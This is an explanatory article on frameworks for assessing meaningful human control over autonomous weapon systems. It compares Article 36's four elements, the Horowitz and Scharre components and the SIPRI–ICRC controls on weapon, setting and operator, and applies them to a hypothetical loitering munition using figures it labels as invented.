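# Indicator frameworks for meaningful human control over weapons

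## What human control over weapons means and why people want to check it

Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand and influence an attack enough for it to count as their decision. The demand arose over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Since then, governments, researchers and campaign groups have tried to turn the demand into lists of conditions that someone could check against a particular weapon. An indicator framework is such a list, together with the evidence that would show whether a weapon meets each condition.

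### Remotely operated and autonomous weapons

An air force that wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar could send a remotely operated drone. The crew watches the drone's video from far away, finds the radar, judges that it is a lawful target and fires a missile at it. Britain's Reaper drones work this way. The government told parliament in 2012 that every use of their weapons depended on commands from the flight crew.

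The air force could instead send a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles over an area until its sensors find something to attack. The operator chooses the search area and launches the munition. It carries a target profile, the sensor data it treats as the sign of a target, which in this case is the signal of a certain type of radar. When its receiver picks up a matching signal, the munition dives without anyone approving that particular strike.

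The drone crew knows which radar the missile will hit, where the radar is and when the missile will arrive, while the munition's operator knows only what type of signal will trigger an attack and roughly where it will happen. If three radars of that type are in the area, the munition may attack whichever one transmits first, which depends on when the enemy crews switch them on. A mobile radar that was in an empty field at launch may be parked beside a clinic an hour later.

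In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concludes that users must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, because they cannot know which strike will happen. That judgment has to cover the whole area and the whole time the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and duration.

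The definition does not depend on how sophisticated a weapon is, and it does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine fits it because a person or vehicle sets the mine off without an operator taking part at that moment. A drone that steers itself but leaves the attack to its crew does not fit, nor does software that only recommends targets to an officer. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on the subject, states explicitly that setting the parameters beforehand does not count as intervention.

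Armed forces have used some of these weapons for years, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and watched by an operator who can call off the attack. The ICRC worries that armed forces are now loosening those restraints, as developers build more mobile weapons for more kinds of target.

### Why people want control

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, identifies three worries behind the demand for human control. The first is accountability. If an autonomous weapon malfunctions and kills the wrong people, the operator can truthfully say he did not choose them, and there may be no one to hold accountable. The second is moral responsibility. Weighing likely civilian deaths against a military gain is a moral judgement, and some people believe a human should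 make it even if a machine could do so legally. The third is safety, since a weapon that finds its own targets could repeat the same mistake on many of them before anyone stops it.

An assessor would look for different evidence depending on their main concern. One focused on accountability would want to see the chain of command and the records of who knew what, while one focused on safety would ask for test results.

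People also disagree about what human control adds to existing law. The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Horowitz and Scharre describe one view, which they lean towards, that human control is just a way to make sure armed forces can obey those rules. On the other view, it is a separate requirement, so a weapon that never struck an unlawful target could still be unacceptable. Only a checklist based on this second view could give a reason to reject such a weapon.

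### Where the phrase came from

The term "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013, in *Killer Robots* by Article 36, a British campaign group concerned with harm from weapons. The group is easy to confuse with article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to review the legality of new weapons.

Article 36 was responding to a muddle in British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. The note added that this would be legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Both statements could be true only if "human control" meant very little. Article 36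 pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of human control does not by itself rule anything out.

The group therefore asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. In its first sketch, this involved people having adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a human taking a positive action to start the attack, and accountability for the result. By 2016 it had developed the sketch into four elements. Ship-mounted anti-missile guns already fired automatically, and people defended them on the ground that the operator understood the sensors and controlled where and for how long they were active. The group saw that the main difficulty was deciding how tight those limits had to be, on which the doctrine note gave no guidance.

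### A phrase that many could accept

States quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control". In May 2014 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. Many of them welcomed the phrase as a basis for discussion, while others said it needed more work. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains the phrase's appeal. A minister with no technical training can understand it, people can use it without predicting the future of robotics, and it fits a body of law that already assumes human judgement. UNIDIR added that a precise definition was perhaps unnecessary, because the laws of war contain other undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering".

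That is a fair point about treaties, but it does little to help someone assess a weapon. UNIDIR itself described two very different readings of control. Some people think an operator must monitor the system and make every decision to attack, while others think a reliable and predictable design can provide enough control without a human involved in each attack. People also disagreed about what humans were supposed to control: the weapon, its critical functions such as selecting targets, or each attack. Two assessors could examine the loitering munition and reach opposite verdicts that were both consistent with the phrase. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, the phrase risked becoming a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase".

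Other wordings have not removed the difficulty. The United States, in a Pentagon directive of November 2012, had already chosen "appropriate levels of human judgment". Another option is "sufficient control". Britain later adopted "context-appropriate human involvement", which campaigners criticised in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* for its lack of detail, and recent UN drafts use "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The noun matters somewhat, because an officer can exercise judgement before launch and then walk away, whereas "control" suggests that he can still affect what happens. But somebody has to decide what counts as meaningful, appropriate or sufficient, and none of the formulas includes a method for assessors to do so.

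The 2026 negotiations followed the same pattern. In September the parties to the convention agreed by consensus on a non-binding text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement but no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and was disappointed, so its tone needs some discounting. Still, the missing terms are among those an assessor could most easily have tied to evidence. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that "control" and "human judgment" in the text created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

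In November the parties gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that they left open whether it would be legally binding. Any party can block a decision in this forum, so broad wording is useful to negotiators.

### From principle to verdict

An assessor has to fill in details that the principle leaves out before reaching a definite conclusion about a particular weapon. One example is the requirement that an operator can intervene in time. This requirement has a basis in law, because attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the attack would do excessive harm to civilians. The table applies the requirement to the loitering munition, using invented figures.

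| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The general demand | People keep meaningful human control over attacks |
| Condition | One requirement in a framework | The operator can intervene in time |
| Indicator | Something observable that serves as evidence for the condition | Seconds in which the operator can still stop the strike |
| Threshold | The value of the indicator at which the condition counts as met | At least 20 seconds |
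| Verdict | The finding for this weapon | 23 seconds, so the condition is met |

An alert reaches the operator 30 seconds before impact. An abort order takes 2 seconds to travel over the radio link, and the munition cannot break off in its last 5 seconds, so the operator has 30 − 2 − 5 = 23 seconds to press the abort button. The threshold comes from trials in which 19 out of 20 trained operators recognised a wrong target and pressed the abort button within 20 seconds.

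The subtraction is objective, but everything else about the test involves a choice. For example, a government that understands control as careful judgement before launch may deny that the condition is necessary. The ICRC would not go that far, but where a weapon does not allow the user to intervene, the ICRC asks for an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup.

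The indicator can also be disputed. If an assessor checked only that the control panel has an abort button, the munition would pass even with its radio link jammed. The 20-second figure comes from rested operators who each watched one munition. Someone supervising ten of them at night, under fire, may need twice as long. Measurement cannot settle whether 19 out of 20 is good enough, because that depends on how many wrong strikes people are prepared to accept.

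A verdict on the whole weapon needs one more decision, about how to combine this condition with all the others.

### Who would use a checklist

The most obvious users are the officials who carry out weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so they must be able to predict how it will behave. If a later modification alters what the weapon does, the state must review it again. The ICRC applies this requirement to machine-learning software that changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets.

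States conduct these reviews themselves, and outsiders may never see them. Britain, for example, did not publish its reviews in 2013. The campaign group Article 36 argued that if a British weapon needs human involvement to pass review, the reviewers must have some definition of that involvement, and that without one it is hard to see how they can do the review properly. The ICRC regards reviews as essential but not as a replacement for international limits, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires for these weapons.

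Designers would want to know the same conditions earlier, while they can still shorten a radio delay or redesign an alert. The review covers expected use in general, but a commander has to decide on a specific launch, such as a two-hour flight over a particular valley tonight, with whatever is known about who lives there. Treaty negotiators could use a checklist to find out whether they agree on more than the wording.

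Researchers and campaigners outside government have much less information. They can read brochures, official statements and accounts of battles, but test data and rules of engagement are usually secret. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a given attack. Critics may therefore be unable to fill in the most important item on the checklist.

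A checklist needs to be both reliable and valid, whoever uses it. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent assessors give the same case the same score. It is poor if one reviewer passes the munition and another with the same file fails it. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects what the assessors want to measure. It is poor if they all agree on the 23 seconds but the operator has learned to trust the machine and lets every strike go ahead without looking at the screen.

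## Article 36's four elements and the questions they put to a weapon

In April 2016 Article 36, the British campaign group, gave diplomats in Geneva a paper that broke meaningful human control into four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the goal, the weapon and the surroundings
- human judgement and action at the right moment, with a chance to intervene later
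- accountability that meets a certain standard

The group started from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding the situation, has no real control over the weapon. The four elements describe what such a person lacks.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 also wrote a fuller version with Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, for the same meeting. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) applies the elements first to technology in general and then to weapons.

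### What each element is for

The technology element is meant to stop a weapon from doing something nobody intended. A weapon is predictable if people can expect it to respond in certain ways. It is reliable if it rarely fails and causes no unwanted harm when it fails. It is transparent if its ordinary users can understand how it works. Roff and Moyes add that users should be able to query the system about its goals and reasoning, and that designers should design for a practical user, "not for an ideal user in a lab".

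A loitering munition can work as designed and still hit the wrong thing because the operator knew too little when he launched it. Article 36 therefore asks for information on three subjects. The user needs to know the objective, including the consequences the commander wants to avoid. He needs to know what the weapon will treat as a target and how it applies force, since a large explosive warhead endangers far more of the surroundings than a narrow projectile. He also needs to know the place, including whether civilians are there. Several people may gather this information, but at some point somebody needs all of it to make an informed judgement.

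Limits on area and duration also belong here. Article 36 argues that predictability depends mainly on how a weapon interacts with its surroundings, so even a very consistent machine is unpredictable in a place the user does not know. In equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer operation means less control, but a big stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. Time matters because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's intentions may change after launch.

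The element of timely judgement and action requires a person to activate the weapon while the facts they are relying on are still true. Article 36 says that some way of stopping the weapon "may be necessary" if it operates for a long time.

Roff and Moyes are firmer about the need for a means of intervention but looser about what it could be. They allow intervention by "another system, process, or human", and say that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off could satisfy that wording without any person involved. An assessor who measures how many seconds an operator has to press an abort button is applying a stricter reading.

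Accountability is meant to ensure that someone answers for harm. It extends beyond the commander to the organisations that build and maintain the weapon and supply the information. Roff and Moyes think it also makes people take more care beforehand, because they expect to face consequences. An assessor would have to look for it in military procedures, and perhaps in what happened after earlier mistakes, because it can't be observed in the weapon itself.

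### Control before, during and after use

Roff and Moyes divide control into three periods. Before a conflict, it depends on design, development, purchasing and training. During an attack, a commander uses the guidance supplied with the weapon to weigh the expected result against the risks in a particular place. After the attack, investigations and sanctions establish who was responsible.

Roff and Moyes doubted that designers would build in human control on their own. There was no agreement on what form that control should take, and military and commercial secrecy limited public discussion. Scientists have sometimes held back, as biologists did with their moratorium on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, but Roff and Moyes thought it unreasonable to expect such restraint without outside pressure.

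For the period afterwards, they rely partly on existing law, under which a commander is responsible for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes only if he had effective control over those subordinates. Roff had suggested treating advanced autonomous weapons rather like the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, so that a commander could be guilty of neglect of duty if he failed to train and look after them properly. Investigators could then question the commander, but the analogy covers carelessness better than accidents that no reasonable preparation would have prevented.

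Spreading control out in this way makes it harder to assess. The evidence is in test reports, mission plans and disciplinary files held by different offices. Officials who review a weapon before purchase can see only the test reports.

### Why each attack needs its own decision

On this view, careful design and later punishment do not make up for a lack of control during the attack. Article 36 had already asked for control over "individual attacks" in its 2013 paper, and said that control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed fresh consideration.

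By 2016 Article 36 had a legal argument for this. Additional Protocol I places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be humans. They must verify the target, judge the military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and be able to cancel the attack. The group concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. Programming the judgement into the weapon beforehand would not satisfy the rules, which require people to decide case by case.

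The group feared that autonomy would otherwise stretch the meaning of "attack". If a commander could treat a month of hunting for armoured vehicles across a province as one attack, he might approve it based on the overall result he expected, even though many of its strikes would be unlawful if judged separately. Weapons reviews would be little help, since the reviewers would be using the same stretched concept. Roff and Moyes therefore want control at the tactical level and do not accept a general's broad order as a substitute.

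The law does not define where one attack ends and another begins. Both 2016 papers accept that a single attack can involve several strikes on several objects. Article 36 gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. Attacking them together might be reasonable if they are in a bounded area that the commander knows about, but becomes harder to justify as they spread out and the commander knows less about the area. Article 36 does not say how far apart they can be before the justification fails. If a loitering munition's search area contains three enemy radars, two assessors could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the operator has approved one attack or three.

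### Questions for a weapons reviewer

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper for the UN expert group, turns the elements into questions for the officials who carry out weapons reviews. Article 36 also wanted a treaty obligation to ensure human control. Reviewers test weapons against existing law, so without that obligation they would have no specific basis for asking about human control.

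The table gives the main questions in shortened form. The right-hand column applies them to the loitering munition and is only an illustration.

| Subject | Question for the reviewer | Applied to the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Which military objects match it, and what else might, including people? | Do any civilian transmitters send a similar signal? |
| Area | Can the user confine the strikes to a space he can assess? | Can the operator set a boundary that the munition will not cross? |
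| Duration | Can the user keep the operation short enough to foresee changes? | How far could a mobile radar travel during the flight? |
| Physical effects | Is the warhead appropriate, given the uncertainty about time and place? | What would the blast do beside a clinic? |
| Reporting back | Does the commander learn enough to decide whether to continue? | Does he see the surroundings or only an alert? |
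| Deactivation | Can he switch the system off or change its settings after activation? | Does the abort order get through when the enemy jams the radio? |
| Accountability | Do procedures cover both command responsibility and technical performance? | Who answers for an error in the stored radar signals? |

These questions are much closer than the 2016 elements to something an assessor can check. For example, testers could answer the question about target profiles by exposing the sensor to civilian objects and counting the false matches. Article 36 asks for performance data from realistic conditions, because a profile that works on a test range may fail elsewhere.

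The paper also covers what counts as a new weapon. If a drone that its crew used to control starts taking firing instructions from a separate computer, the reviewers have to assess the whole arrangement again, even though the aircraft has not changed.

But nearly every question in the original includes the word "sufficient" or "sufficiently", and Article 36 says it has not drawn a clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. It offers a set of smaller tests that reviewers may have to consider together. A system with a broad target profile might need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow profile. A munition that reacts only to one type of military radar could perhaps search a whole valley. A weapon that reacts to any large, warm vehicle would also react to buses there, so its user might have to confine it to a stretch of road he had just checked. How much tighter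 the limits should be depends on how many civilian objects match the profile. This is sensible, but it means that no single maximum area suits every weapon.

### Horowitz and Scharre's shorter list

Horowitz and Scharre proposed three components of meaningful human control in 2015, after studying the 2013 requirements and how armed forces already used weapons. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions. The second is that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The third is that designers, testers and trainers have done what is needed to give operators effective control.

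They argued that a definition would not win support if it ruled out weapons that armed forces use without controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers for information. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot.

They argued mainly against a stricter May 2014 list by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental group of experts. The table compares the three.

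| Issue | ICRAC, 2014 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Article 36, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the situation | Full awareness of the target area | Enough to ensure the action is lawful | Accurate information on objective, weapon and context |
| Stopping an attack | Always possible, and rapidly | Not required | May be necessary if the weapon operates for long |
| What people must control | The attack | Left open | Each individual attack |
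| Accountability | Not among the standards | A result of informed decisions | A separate element |

Horowitz and Scharre point out that nobody has ever had full awareness of a battlefield and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. They prefer the standard of "adequate" information that Article 36 proposed in 2013. They are surely right about information, because a standard that almost no past attack has met cannot help distinguish autonomous weapons from others.

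The rock is a weaker argument against requiring a way to stop an attack, because it lands within seconds, close to where the thrower aimed. A loitering munition may search for two hours, and in that time a radar can move next to a clinic. Article 36's approach works for both cases because it makes intervention more important the longer a weapon operates. However, Horowitz and Scharre include training among their essential components, and Article 36's four elements do not name it.

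### Uptake among researchers and campaigners

Versions of the elements soon appeared in other proposals. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020), a master's project written at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, compares many of these proposals. In 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, proposed a treaty based on three groups of components. These covered decision-making, such as understanding the system and having time to deliberate; technology, including predictability and the ability to intervene; and operational limits on time, space and types of target.

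This agreement partly reflects overlapping membership, since Article 36 had staff in ICRAC and helped to found the Campaign. Musco Eklund gives better evidence of agreement by comparing Article 36 with the ICRC, the United States and the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, an expert group with German government funding. In that comparison, all four addressed understanding the weapon, understanding its environment, predictability and reliability, and human intervention, but only Article 36 and the panel addressed accountability.

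The agreement is also weaker than it first appears. The panel wanted operators to be able to intervene at any point, while Article 36 asked for "timely" intervention and the United States asked for clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions. Musco Eklund tests the panel's strict version on sensor-fuzed submunitions, which are already in service. A projectile releases two of them over a chosen area. Each one detonates if its sensor finds an object that matches its target profile, and otherwise destroys itself. No one can call them off after launch. An assessor using the strict version would have to fail them, but they might pass under Article 36's wording if the area and time are small enough.

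Musco Eklund also considers the use of weapons outside armed conflict, where human rights law sets the rules. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which soldiers killed three suspected IRA members, believing they were about to set off a bomb. The suspects were unarmed and there was no bomb. The court found a violation in how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation, but not in the soldiers' actions. This supports the idea that control begins well before anyone fires. It also means that a weapon with enough human control for a battlefield might not have enough for policing.

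### Article 36's position since 2024

The group's recent proposals are shorter. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Article 36 (2024) asks for a treaty that would require users to understand a system (including what would trigger it), evaluate the context, and limit the area and duration, each to a sufficient degree. The treaty would prohibit systems that people cannot use in this way. The listed duties do not include intervention or accountability, but the list is not exhaustive.

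The submission says that anti-missile systems such as Iron Dome could meet these duties, because their users can understand and confine them.

Article 36 also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, because it considers such targeting dehumanising. It adds that these weapons might fail to spare soldiers who have surrendered or been wounded, and might be biased by race, age or gender. Under such a ban, an assessor would have to reject an anti-personnel system even if its operator understood it perfectly and confined it to a small area for five minutes, although the four elements alone would give no reason to reject it.

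In August 2024 Article 36 called the UN expert group's draft a good summary of the obligations needed for meaningful human control, but said fundamental elements were missing. By January 2026 the draft no longer included its wording on predictability and reliability, which Human Rights Watch wanted restored. The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, still uses much of the 2016 framework. In March 2026 it told the expert group that people cannot adequately understand a system's effects unless the system is predictable and reliable. By August it was complaining that states had not dealt with anti-personnel systems (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

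### The argument over "sufficient"

Critics say that such wording postpones the hard decision. Musco Eklund concluded in 2020 that meaningful human control was still too poorly defined to base any regulation on. If a treaty said only that humans must understand a weapon, each state could decide what understanding meant. She accepts that the laws of war contain other imprecise terms, but those apply to weapons in general. She thinks it is much harder to use an imprecise term to restrict one category of weapon that states have not managed to define either. Russia was more sceptical, and in 2017 doubted that anyone could develop criteria for meaningful control without politicising the issue.

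Article 36 replies to critics of the word "meaningful" that any other adjective would also need defining, and that it had always offered the phrase "meaningful human control" as a way to organise the debate. Existing law does not settle how much control is enough either, since it does not specify how much a commander must know about an area before his legal judgement counts as informed. Roff and Moyes go further and accept part of Russia's complaint, saying that how much control is enough is a political choice, which governments will make according to their interests.

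In its 2024 submission, Article 36 proposes agreeing on short general rules and then judging particular technologies against them. A treaty could not settle in advance, for example, whether a machine-learning system that recognises enemy tanks is understandable enough, because that would depend on how the system works and how its output affects the rest of the weapon.

This is a reasonable answer for treaty drafters, who often agree on a general rule and leave its application for later. It is less satisfactory for weapons reviews, because the government that decides whether control is sufficient is usually the one that wants the weapon, and it may never publish its reasons. Article 36 suggests that states share good practice once a treaty exists, but this would not oblige one state to accept another's threshold. Two reviewers could both say they had followed the 2017 questions even if one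 approved a two-hour search and the other insisted on twenty minutes.

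## The SIPRI–ICRC controls on weapon, setting and operator

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts safeguards into controls on the weapon, controls on its surroundings and controls through the people who operate it. The framework's central idea is that if one kind is weak, the others have to be stronger. For example, whether a two-hour search is too long depends on where the weapon is searching and who is watching it. These controls are things that someone can adjust, whereas Article 36's elements describe what a person in control needs.

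The ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) carried out the work jointly. It drew on a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 with about 30 experts, including Richard Moyes of Article 36. The experts worked through fictional but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, varying the presence of civilians, the target profile, the communication links and how long the weapon could loiter. No single combination of controls seemed likely to suit every situation.

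The experts also disagreed about the law. Some thought better technology could eventually replace most of the user's control during an attack, while others thought the law requires human judgement however good the machine is. Both groups still accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum.

### Weapons that their surroundings trigger

The core problem for Boulanin and colleagues is that something in the weapon's surroundings triggers the strike, so the user doesn't choose the specific target, time or place.

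Better engineering does not remove uncertainty about the outcome of using a weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes between predicting the process by which a system works and predicting the outcome. A munition with simple rules might recognise a troop carrier every time, but its user still can't predict the outcome without knowing which vehicles will drive past. Machine learning makes the process hard to predict as well.

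The controls are meant to reduce this unpredictability or compensate for it. A shorter search reduces it because fewer vehicles can drive past, while an abort button may let the operator stop a bad strike that he could not foresee. Together, the controls should give the user reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and ensure that each attack reflects his judgement and intent.

Boulanin and colleagues consider that an attack starts when the user activates the weapon, because everything in the area that matches the target profile is in danger from then on. In 2025 the ICRC took the same view and added that each engagement of a specific person or object is a separate attack. A weapon that strikes three radars in turn would therefore carry out three attacks.

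### Controls on the weapon

The most direct controls restrict what the weapon can do, for example by narrowing its target profile to one type of tank. The user can limit the search area and time, and may be able to program the weapon not to strike particular schools and hospitals. A smaller warhead limits the damage. A fail-safe can make the weapon shut down, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area.

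Designers have to make these settings possible during development, since a user can't shorten a search if the software has no timer. Mission planners and users then choose the values for a particular attack. An assessor could ask the manufacturer how often the weapon mistakes civilian objects for targets in tests, and how often its fail-safe fails. The military unit could supply the settings it used in the attack.

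Boulanin and colleagues doubt that such settings are enough in most modern fighting. An object's legal protection can depend on how people are using it at the time, but a target profile records only its physical features. A user can reasonably assume that a warship will still be a military target in an hour, but a bridge is a military target only in some circumstances and may look the same to a sensor in all of them.

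### Controls on the setting

Armed forces can also choose or change the place where the weapon operates. They can restrict the weapon to open sea or empty desert, or declare an exclusion zone for civilian ships and aircraft. On land they can use fences, signs and voice warnings to keep people out.

Controlling the setting falls mainly to commanders and the forces around the weapon when they plan and carry out an attack. An assessor would want to know when someone last observed the area, how much traffic normally passes through it, and how troops enforced any exclusion zone. Officials who review a weapon before purchase won't have this information, because nobody has yet chosen where to use it, but they could limit their approval to certain surroundings.

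How well these controls work depends on whether users can predict changes in the area, observe it and control access to it, and on whether the enemy can interfere. An air force can close the airspace over its own base, but users of loitering munitions often have little control over access to the area, for example when the target is on a road behind enemy lines.

Landmines show how such controls can fail. Armies put fences and warning signs around minefields, but these did not protect civilians well enough, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that people stayed out of the area.

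### Controls through the operator

An operator who supervises a weapon needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a way to do so, such as a radio link. The ICRC set out these requirements in 2019, drawing on experience with civilian autonomous systems.

Designers build the screen, the link and the abort function. Trainers then prepare the operator, who supervises the weapon during the attack. The best evidence would probably come from user trials before deployment, which can show whether people like the eventual operators understand what the weapon is doing and stay mentally engaged. An assessor could also ask for training records and for the delay between the operator's decision and the weapon's response, which can range from milliseconds to minutes.

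People are poor at supervising machines, even with good equipment. Operators who trust a system too much stop checking it, and those who trust it too little ignore correct information. An operator whose attention has drifted may not grasp the situation in time in an emergency. The American Patriot air-defence system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in 2003, and the commander in charge described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, the ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina suggests that autonomous systems may need to work at human speed so that people can intervene.

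Boulanin and colleagues also cite a staffing formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

The number of people needed (N<sub>h</sub>) is the number of vehicles (N<sub>v</sub>) plus the number of payloads they carry (N<sub>p</sub>), plus one safety officer. A munition with one payload would need three people, and ten such munitions would need 21. The ICRC (2021) notes that one attraction of autonomous weapons is that armed forces can operate more of them with fewer people. A force that followed the formula would lose much of that advantage.

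Like Article 36, Boulanin and colleagues do not count unthinking approval of each strike as control. They say a weapon used this way may effectively be autonomous even though it looks remotely controlled.

### Legal, ethical and operational reasons for control

People want control for legal, ethical and operational reasons, which sometimes call for different measures. The law requires the user of an autonomous weapon to be able to foresee and limit its effects. If an army uses one against crewed tanks in an empty desert, a narrow target profile and the absence of civilians do much to make this possible. Boulanin and colleagues accept that weapons aimed at objects might not need supervision in a few narrow circumstances.

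Using the weapon in an empty desert does little to address the ethical objection that a person, not a machine process, should decide to kill the tank crews. A person can also choose to hold back even when a strike would be lawful. Taken strictly, the ethical objection would rule out almost all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those aimed at unoccupied military objects such as missiles. People who judge weapons by their results might accept less supervision if it led to fewer deaths.

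The army also has to protect its own tanks, so it may need to keep them out of the area even if neither the law nor the ethical objection requires it. In other cases, military needs leave less room for supervision. The crew of a ship facing many missiles can't consider each one separately, so they have to rely more on a narrow target profile and clear surroundings.

Adding operators makes mistakes less likely because they can check one another's work, but it may leave none of them feeling responsible for the decision.

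Boulanin and colleagues tell users to balance legal compliance, moral responsibility and military effectiveness. But a commander may not break the law to be more effective, so it makes more sense to treat legal compliance as a minimum and then ask what the other two aims add.

### Applying the controls to an anti-vehicle weapon

A hypothetical loitering munition searches a valley road for one type of armoured troop carrier, which it recognises by shape and heat. The army wants it to search for 40 minutes. About one civilian truck or bus passes every minute, and in tests the munition mistook 1 in 200 such vehicles for a troop carrier. If no real target appears first, the chance of at least one mistaken match is 1 − (199/200)<sup>40</sup>, or about 18%.

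The table shows how the army could reduce that risk. All the figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and as common in the field as in tests.

| Arrangement | Civilian vehicles passing | Mistaken matches the operator stops | Chance of a wrong strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-minute search, no other control | 40 | None | 18% |
| Search cut to 4 minutes | 4 | None | 2% |
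| Road closed to 9 in 10 vehicles | 4 | None | 2% |
| Operator watching live video | 40 | 9 in 10 | 2% |
| Road closed and operator watching | 4 | 9 in 10 | 0.2% |

Three of these arrangements carry the same risk in theory, but each can fail in a different way. The short search may end before a troop carrier appears. Closing the road requires troops or a local authority that can stop traffic. If the enemy jams the video link, the risk with an operator rises from 2% back to 18%.

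Boulanin and colleagues therefore want users to plan for jamming and rely more on other controls, such as a fail-safe that ends the mission when the link drops. Where the enemy can't interfere, the operator could supervise less closely while the munition flies to the valley and more closely once it is armed and searching.

The percentages cover only misidentification. The munition might correctly identify a troop carrier but attack it beside a school, where the blast would kill children, or while its crew is trying to surrender. An assessor would need to consider these cases separately, and the operator would need an image that shows more than the vehicle.

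The ICRC would probably reject all five arrangements. In its 2025 paper, it says activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. It is debatable whether that applies when the risk is 0.2%. But the ICRC also wants a treaty to allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and even the safest arrangement leaves four civilian vehicles on the road.

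### The ICRC's move towards fixed limits

The 2020 report presented its authors' views, not official ICRC policy. The ICRC had not yet decided whether limits should be binding law, policy standards or shared practice. In May 2021 it called for binding rules and cited the report as part of the basis for its position. The ICRC proposed two prohibitions and kept the three kinds of control as limits on weapons that would not be prohibited.

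| Issue | June 2020 report | ICRC position, 2021 | ICRC paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons aimed at people | Supervision or direct control likely to be needed in all circumstances | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Design and test for predictability | Prohibit | Prohibit, probably including many that use machine learning |
| Other targets | Choose targets and profiles to reduce risk | Limit, for example to objects that are military by nature | Only objects that are military by nature |
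| Presence of civilians | Avoid, exclude or compensate with other controls | Limit, for example to places without civilians | Only places without civilians |
| Duration and area | Adjust to circumstances | Limit | Limit, along with the number of engagements |
| Supervision | Needed in most cases | Required | Required as far as feasible, otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

The 2021 position gave examples of possible limits, such as using autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature and only where there are no civilians. The 2025 paper makes both limits requirements. Objects that are military by nature include tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a military target only while they are using it, so an autonomous weapon could not target it under the 2025 requirements.

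The ICRC based these proposals partly on its reading of existing law and partly on the history of other weapons. In 1996 states agreed on rules for landmines that included fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stayed active. Most governments decided these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and agreed to ban them the following year. The ICRC also points out that bans have worked best when adopted before armed forces started using a weapon, as with blinding lasers.

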